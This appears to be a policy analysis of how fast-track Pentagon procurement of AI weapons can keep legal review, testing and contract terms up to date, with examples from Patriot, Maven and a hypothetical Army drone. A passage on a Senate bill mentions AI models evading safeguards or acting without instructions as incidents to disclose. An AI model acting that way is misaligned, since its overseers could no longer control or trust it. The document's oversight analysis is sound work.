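Much of that information is secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and only a short summary is public. A 2026 friendly-fire incident in Kuwait may eventually be instructive, but New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes conflicting accounts of whether a Patriot or a fighter jet was responsible.

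Auditors mostly publish findings about money and time. GAO counted awards, spending and follow-on production in its work on OTAs because it had set out to answer questions about those. Programme offices do the same. Hawley's 2007 report notes that Army testers classed soldiers' performance as a "supportability" issue, separate from how well the system performed. Counting faults would not settle the matter either, because thorough testers find more of them, so the better-reviewed route could easily have the worse record.

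### The case for reviewing sooner, on a faster route

Supporters of fast routes can also cite Patriot in their favour. Hawley calls ordinary procurement an "irreversible waterfall", in which officials fix detailed requirements at the start and leave most of the serious evaluation until just before a major decision, when the design is nearly finished. If testers then find that operators cannot supervise the software, the programme has neither the time nor the money to redesign it. Hawley thinks engineers often have to work out how people and automation fit together by trial and error, with experienced users and a prototype. A fast route can provide both in its first year.

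Ordinary test results also go out of date. DOT&E complained in its 2002 report that a major programme office had implied its operational test was irrelevant after 18 months because the system had changed so much. An office that tests every release would at least be examining something close to what the troops have.

Smaller purchases make it easier to act when a system performs badly. If the Army has bought 50 drones and they confuse tractors with tanks, it can send them back without much embarrassment. That is much harder after a production agreement worth billions, like the one the Army signed for the IVAS headset.

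The approach worked for a Navy targeting pod called ATFLIR. The Navy sent early models to the war in Afghanistan, where their lasers were too unreliable to guide bombs, and commanders decided not to use them in combat. Improved pods later supported dozens of laser-guided weapons in Iraq with complete success, according to DOT&E.

The best reply is that a prototype is hard to withdraw once it is fielded. Commanders could leave the ATFLIR pods unused, presumably because they had other ways to aim bombs. They had less choice with Patriot. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war. Hawley writes that, "luckily", Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

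Software can become just as hard to remove. Until recently, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American. The president ordered its removal in February 2026, and the department was still moving work to other systems in September. A brigade whose drones are the only ones that can get through jamming will not want to give them up because a tester has raised a safety concern.

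This reply applies to any weapon in service, however the military bought it. Patriot stayed in service too. But a fast route can put a weapon into service with much less evidence behind it. The argument for early user testing is therefore convincing when soldiers try a prototype on a range and the Army can still reject it, and much weaker when the first real trial is a combat deployment.

### Did the Pentagon tear down more than it built?

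Kane and Chaudhry made the fullest case about the recent reforms in August 2026. They do not want the old system back. In their view, the barriers that the Pentagon waived were "long overdue for removal", but it never built the capacity to evaluate what it was now free to deploy. They identify five shortfalls:

- **People:** the department has too few machine-learning engineers, and a security clearance takes most of a year.
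- **Computing:** accrediting a Pentagon-owned facility takes six to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems.
- **Data:** contracts often leave the department without rights to train AI on data from its own operations.
- **Evaluation:** the department leans on benchmarks that suppliers provide.
- **Permission to run on networks:** a single approval can take 12 to 18 months, while models change every few months.

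They add that the Responsible AI team began improving its testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout programme and an order to return to the office. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but the department had missed the deadline for all three. It had also missed its July deadline to demonstrate the Pace-Setting Projects, so the waivers had not yet produced the promised speed either.

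Kane and Chaudhry mostly attribute the problems with review to a staff shortage, for which political leaders are partly responsible. They do not compare fast-track and ordinary purchases, and most of the five shortfalls they identify would slow or weaken review on either route.

The "tearing down" in their title fits only part of their evidence. DOT&E lost people, but network approvals remain slow, and no department decision-makers surveyed in mid-2026 reported getting one in under six months. Some of the missing review capacity never existed. An office that took 18 months to approve a fixed piece of software could not have kept up with a model that changed every few months, however many people it had in 2024.

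Kane and Chaudhry's most useful figure comes from tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since. They go too far when they write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct, since a classified count could exist. Their claim that the Pentagon relies on suppliers to assess their own products also needs qualifying, because the San Francisco court found that the department and outside cloud providers had tested each new Claude model.

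Kane and Chaudhry are persuasive about what to speed up. They would make provisional network approvals normal for fast-changing models but keep an independent capability evaluation that nobody could relax. The network approval is a check on whether software would endanger the network, while the capability evaluation tests whether it does what the supplier claims. For the Army's drone, their proposal would mean getting the software onto the network in weeks while still requiring the test with tractors.

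Their use of Patriot is less convincing. They present it as an automated system "whose failure modes no one has mapped", but testers had found the important one. More evaluators would have saved the Tornado only if one of them could have kept Patriot out of automatic mode until the Army fixed the software or retrained its crews.

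## How can review keep pace with fast buying?

Under most proposals for stronger review, fast buying would continue, but reviewers would be involved earlier and spend their limited time on the changes that matter most. Governments have tried few of these ideas in full, so it is hard to say how much time each would take.

### SIPRI's finding and recommendations

Goussac and Boulanin had trouble tracing states' AI commitments in faster procurement even after studying policy documents from Ukraine, the United States and Britain and interviewing procurement officials and other specialists. A state may be applying its commitments well in unpublished files. But if researchers who interview officials cannot find out what a ministry expects, a small drone company may also struggle to do so.

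They make three recommendations:

1. States should build their commitments into procurement itself. As a first step, procurement rules should refer to the national policy on military AI, which Britain's procurement model does not do.
2. States should publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, required documents and test methods.
3. States should discuss procurement in international talks on military AI, so that each does not have to work out its methods alone.

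Adding the references would take some drafting but wouldn't delay any purchases. Published expectations would take longer to write but could then save time, because suppliers would know what evidence to provide. The acceptable error rate depends on where forces use a system, so a ministry might publish the test method and set the error limit separately for each purchase. International talks are worthwhile but won't help with drone purchases this year.

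### Staged legal review

In a staged review, lawyers join while engineers are still designing the weapon, approve it within written limits, and review it again when it changes in a way they defined in advance. This addresses reviews that start too late to affect the design and updates that nobody sends to the lawyers.

In the Lieber Institute article *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel of a defence technology company, suggests early checkpoints when a company fixes its requirements, settles the software's architecture and tests before deployment. Lawyers, ethics staff and engineers would assess the design together, and would have to refer any unresolved dispute upwards before work continued. At the first checkpoint for the Army's drone, a lawyer could ask for the drone to record every target it attacks, a feature that might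 be expensive to add later. Because these reviewers would work for the company, the state would still need its own review.

Directive 3000.09, through its preliminary legal review, and Australia's official guide already include parts of this staged approach. There appear to be no public figures on whether staged reviews finish sooner. The early stages should cause little delay because they run alongside the engineering, but a buyer of a finished commercial drone arrives after that engineering is done.

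The later stages could cause more delay. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, warns in a commentary that AI replaces the single end point of a weapons review with "a series of gates" that come with each release. It advises developers to keep change logs that show a state exactly what differs between two versions and what the change does not affect. The barristers have a commercial interest in promoting early legal help, but the advice is sound because a good log lets a reviewer concentrate on one altered function instead of starting again.

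### Which software changes should reopen a review?

Under Army policy, if soldiers modify a weapon and substantially change its intended use or expected effects, they invalidate its legal approval. Pump Court Chambers also lists changes to how a system selects or engages targets, and use of a system in a new environment or against a new class of target. It acknowledges that nobody has settled how much change is enough.

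"Substantially" leaves as much to judgement as Buchan's "material change" test does. A better rule would require standard tests for every release and reopen the legal review only for specified changes. For the Army's drone, it might look like this:

| Change | Before anyone uses it |
|---|---|
| New battery software, same recognition model | Standard tests |
| Retraining, with every error rate still within its approved limit | Standard tests, with the results sent to the lawyers |
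| Retraining that takes any error rate past its limit | New legal review |
| A new class of target, such as trucks | New legal review |
| Use in towns after approval for open farmland, even with the same software | New legal review |
| Ability to choose another target after losing the radio link | New legal review and, under US rules, senior review |
| A change that the supplier cannot explain | New legal review |

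The standard tests have to be large enough for testers to detect a worse version. Suppose the approval allows the drone to attack no more than 1 percent of tractors, and an update raises the true rate to 2 percent. If testers replay 50 separate encounters with tractors and require that the drone attack none of them, the worse version will pass about 36 percent of the time. With 299 encounters, it will pass about 0.2 percent of the time. The larger test takes little extra time if testers replay recorded footage.

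Testers should also compare each release with the version the lawyers approved, not just the previous one. If the error rate starts at 0.5 percent and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, no single update looks important, but after a year the rate is 2.9 percent, nearly six times the original.

### Legal review near the front line

Sometimes a unit needs to change a weapon itself. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed an enemy that put tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognised them. A software fix might be needed within hours. Two Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that the Army's legal process could not keep up. A central office reviews weapons for the whole Army, including substantial modifications, and they call this arrangement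 a "single point of failure". They suggest several ways to relieve it:

- Unit lawyers could write preliminary reviews and send them up the legal chain for final approval. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could start while soldiers were still experimenting with the weapon.
- The central office could review the basic system and let lawyers at a theatre headquarters, which commands forces across a region, review later modifications.
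- A board within the central office could put urgent cases first, perhaps with AI to help sort them.

These changes would address slow reviews and might also lead fewer units to skip review, since a unit that expects to wait weeks for an answer may not ask. McKee and Colclough do not estimate the time saved, and no trial of delegated review for autonomous weapons appears to be public. Preliminary drafts alone may not save much time if they still wait in the same queue for final approval.

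The main objection to delegation is that a unit's lawyer may lack the necessary evidence. Suppose engineers retrain the drone to recognise tanks covered in tyres, and it starts to mistake farm trailers loaded with tyres for tanks. A lawyer in a brigade headquarters could not discover this without a test set and someone to run it. Buchan's doubt that a battlefield commander's legal adviser could reach the right engineers applies here too.

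Independence is another problem, because the lawyer works beside the commander who wants the update. Two brigades could also approve different versions of the same drone under different conditions. Goussac and Boulanin warn that iterative procurement "might fragment accountability" if it is unclear who is responsible for each decision.

Letting theatre headquarters approve changes seems the best compromise, but only for changes that don't alter the drone's target classes or autonomy. Testers outside the brigade should supply the test results, and the approval could expire after 30 days unless the central office confirmed it.

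### Contract terms that give reviewers something to review

Even when reviewers are willing and available, a contract may not give them the right to examine the system. The Defense Department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and repairs to AI that cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles. Years later, officials told GAO that they would still welcome vetted clauses. The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets bind a supplier only if an agreement requires them.

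Allenhöfer would start before the contract, with a tender that excludes any product that fails verifiable criteria based on the law of war and gives extra points for qualities such as traceability and robustness. The supply contract would then oblige the manufacturer to cooperate with repeated weapons reviews and make the changes they required. She gives no example of a tender that has worked this way.

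For the Army's drone, a plain version of such a clause could read:

> The supplier will give the Army five working days' notice of each new version. The notice will list what changed, describe any new training data and include the supplier's test results. The Army may test any version, or have someone else test it, on data the supplier has not seen. The supplier will not install a version on a fielded drone until the Army accepts it in writing. The supplier will report within 72 hours any fault that could make the drone attack the wrong target. The supplier will answer questions from the Army's lawyers and make any change that a legal review requires. The Army may suspend any version at any time, and the supplier will then support the last accepted version until it fixes the fault.

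In the hypothetical drone case, a lawyer cleared the drone in March, and the supplier retrained it in May to recognise trucks. Under this clause, the supplier's notice would list trucks as a new class of target, which would reopen the legal review. Testers could run the update on footage of civilian trucks that the supplier had never seen. If a fault appeared only after the brigade deployed in June, the Army could return to the version cleared in March.

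The clause would not cover a unit that used the same version for a new purpose, and it would achieve nothing if an office accepted every update untested. The five-day notice could overlap with the Army's own tests, so it might add little delay. In an emergency, the Army could shorten the notice but still require written acceptance. Because the military holds the power to suspend use, the clause avoids the Defense Department's objection to a supplier's veto. Suppliers would probably charge for supporting old versions.

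*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, proposes more detailed documentation. Contracts would require a "Model Card" describing how a model was built and performs, and a "Data Card" describing its training and test data. An "AI bill of materials" would combine these with the model's training history, third-party components, software dependencies, security test results and the government's rights. A Navy tester who received an Army model would then know what the Army had already checked.

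Courtney also wants a standard clause allowing every part of the department to use, modify and test the AI that any one part buys. The clause would go into the department's supplement to the FAR, so it would not automatically apply to an OTA, and agreements officers would have to add it themselves.

Congress may strengthen the government's rights to contractors' data. Both chambers' versions of the next defence act would presume that the government receives "government purpose rights" in everything a contractor delivers. These rights let the government use and share data for its own work. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would need clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objects in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that the department can already negotiate for the rights it needs. Because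 the presumption would cover only what contractors deliver, it would not help a tester whose contract never required the supplier to deliver the test results.

### Faster certification and shared test facilities

Reviewers could also spend less time on harmless software. Courtney estimates that approval to run on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer, far beyond Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. The Barrier Removal Board can clear individual obstacles, but Courtney would set up a permanent certification board with three levels of scrutiny:

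| Type of AI | Proposed process |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, document summaries and other office tools | Automated checks within 72 hours |
| Intelligence analysis aids, logistics and maintenance tools | A 15-day review when another service has already certified the model |
| Autonomous weapons, targeting and combat systems | A full assurance case, with no fixed time limit |

An assurance case resembles the safety case that Britain requires for military aircraft. The US services set different standards of evidence, so one service may test a model from scratch even after another has certified it. Courtney would also make testers attack a model before certification, for example with inputs designed to fool it.

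The plan is sensible if the level of scrutiny depends on how software is used rather than which product it is, since software can move from one category to another, as Maven did. The plan also creates some awkward incentives. The head of the CDAO, whose job includes speeding up AI adoption, would chair the board. If the board missed its own deadlines in its first 18 months, its authority would return to the services, so reviewers could lose their power because thorough reviews took too long.

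Britain has started to test models on a common platform, the AI Model Arena, which its Defence AI Centre launched as a pilot with the British company Advai in November 2025. According to Goussac and Boulanin, it evaluates models against the Ministry of Defence's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The results give buyers evidence besides the supplier's claims, and sharing the platform could spare several offices from building the same tests. No figures on the time it saves appear to be public.

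Shared testing can save a lot of range time when several forces buy the same product. If three services each spent 15 weeks testing the same drone, they would use 45 weeks. One shared test followed by a two-week local check for each service would take 21 weeks. The local check is still necessary because a benchmark may not reflect a brigade's terrain or operators. Suppliers may also learn to do well on a benchmark that never changes.

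The nearest American equivalent is the set of digital "sandboxes" that LawAI lists among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act. These were still overdue in August.

### Bills before Congress

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Defense Department. As Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported, the department would have 180 days to write reporting rules. The companies would then have to:

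- describe their security practices and who has access to their models
- disclose cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted without instructions
- certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours
- report material weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material

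This would give the department much better information about commercial models already in use without delaying purchases. But the bill mainly concerns security. As Vincent describes it, the bill would require suppliers to report problems, but it would not require anyone to test a model for a new military task or send the results to a lawyer. The company behind the Army's drone might also fall below the threshold.

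The bill does not appear to have become law. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described similar reporting rules as part of his work on the annual defence act, so they could pass as part of that act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of it (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The act still seemed to be pending on 2 November, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that businesses were lobbying over its contents. The House Armed Services Committee has also proposed a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents across the department.

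An earlier bill from Gillibrand, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would do more for review. It would require a senior official to confirm that testing and legal review were complete before forces deployed "high-consequence" AI. That category includes software that recommends targets, which current American weapons reviews probably don't cover. The bill's definition of a contract also includes any "other agreement", so using an OTA should not exempt a purchase from its reporting rules. The department would normally notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a new category of such AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee in June.

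### Who would do the work?

Several of these proposals need people the department does not have:

| Proposal | People needed | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| References to AI policy in procurement rules | A few policy staff | Probably |
| Standard contract clause | Agreements officers to include it and testers to use it | Both are in short supply |
| Staged legal review | Weapons lawyers with technical support | Lawyers exist; AI specialists are scarce |
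| Front-line legal review | Unit and theatre lawyers with access to testers | Lawyers exist, but would need training |
| Tiered certification | A new board with testers from every service | No |
| Supplier reporting | Analysts to read the reports and act on them | Unclear |

Courtney says the certification board would need dedicated posts, and acknowledges that the paper contains no cost estimates. The paper also recommends updating the assurance case for every fielded AI system every year. If all 378 of the department's reported uses of AI were in service, that would mean about three updates every two working days, and the Responsible AI Division had only three staff in February.

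Clear rules on which changes reopen a review would reduce the number of people needed. Suppose the Army has 40 AI-enabled weapons, each updated monthly, and a legal review takes five working days. Reviewing all 480 updates would take 2,400 days a year, which is full-time work for 12 lawyers at 200 days each. If only a quarter of the updates reopened the review, three lawyers could do it. Running the standard tests on every update, at one day each, would also take two or three testers.

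That is a small team for an army, though finding people who understand both weapons and machine learning could take years. The army should probably recruit the testers first, because the lawyers need their results to tell which quarter of the updates to review.
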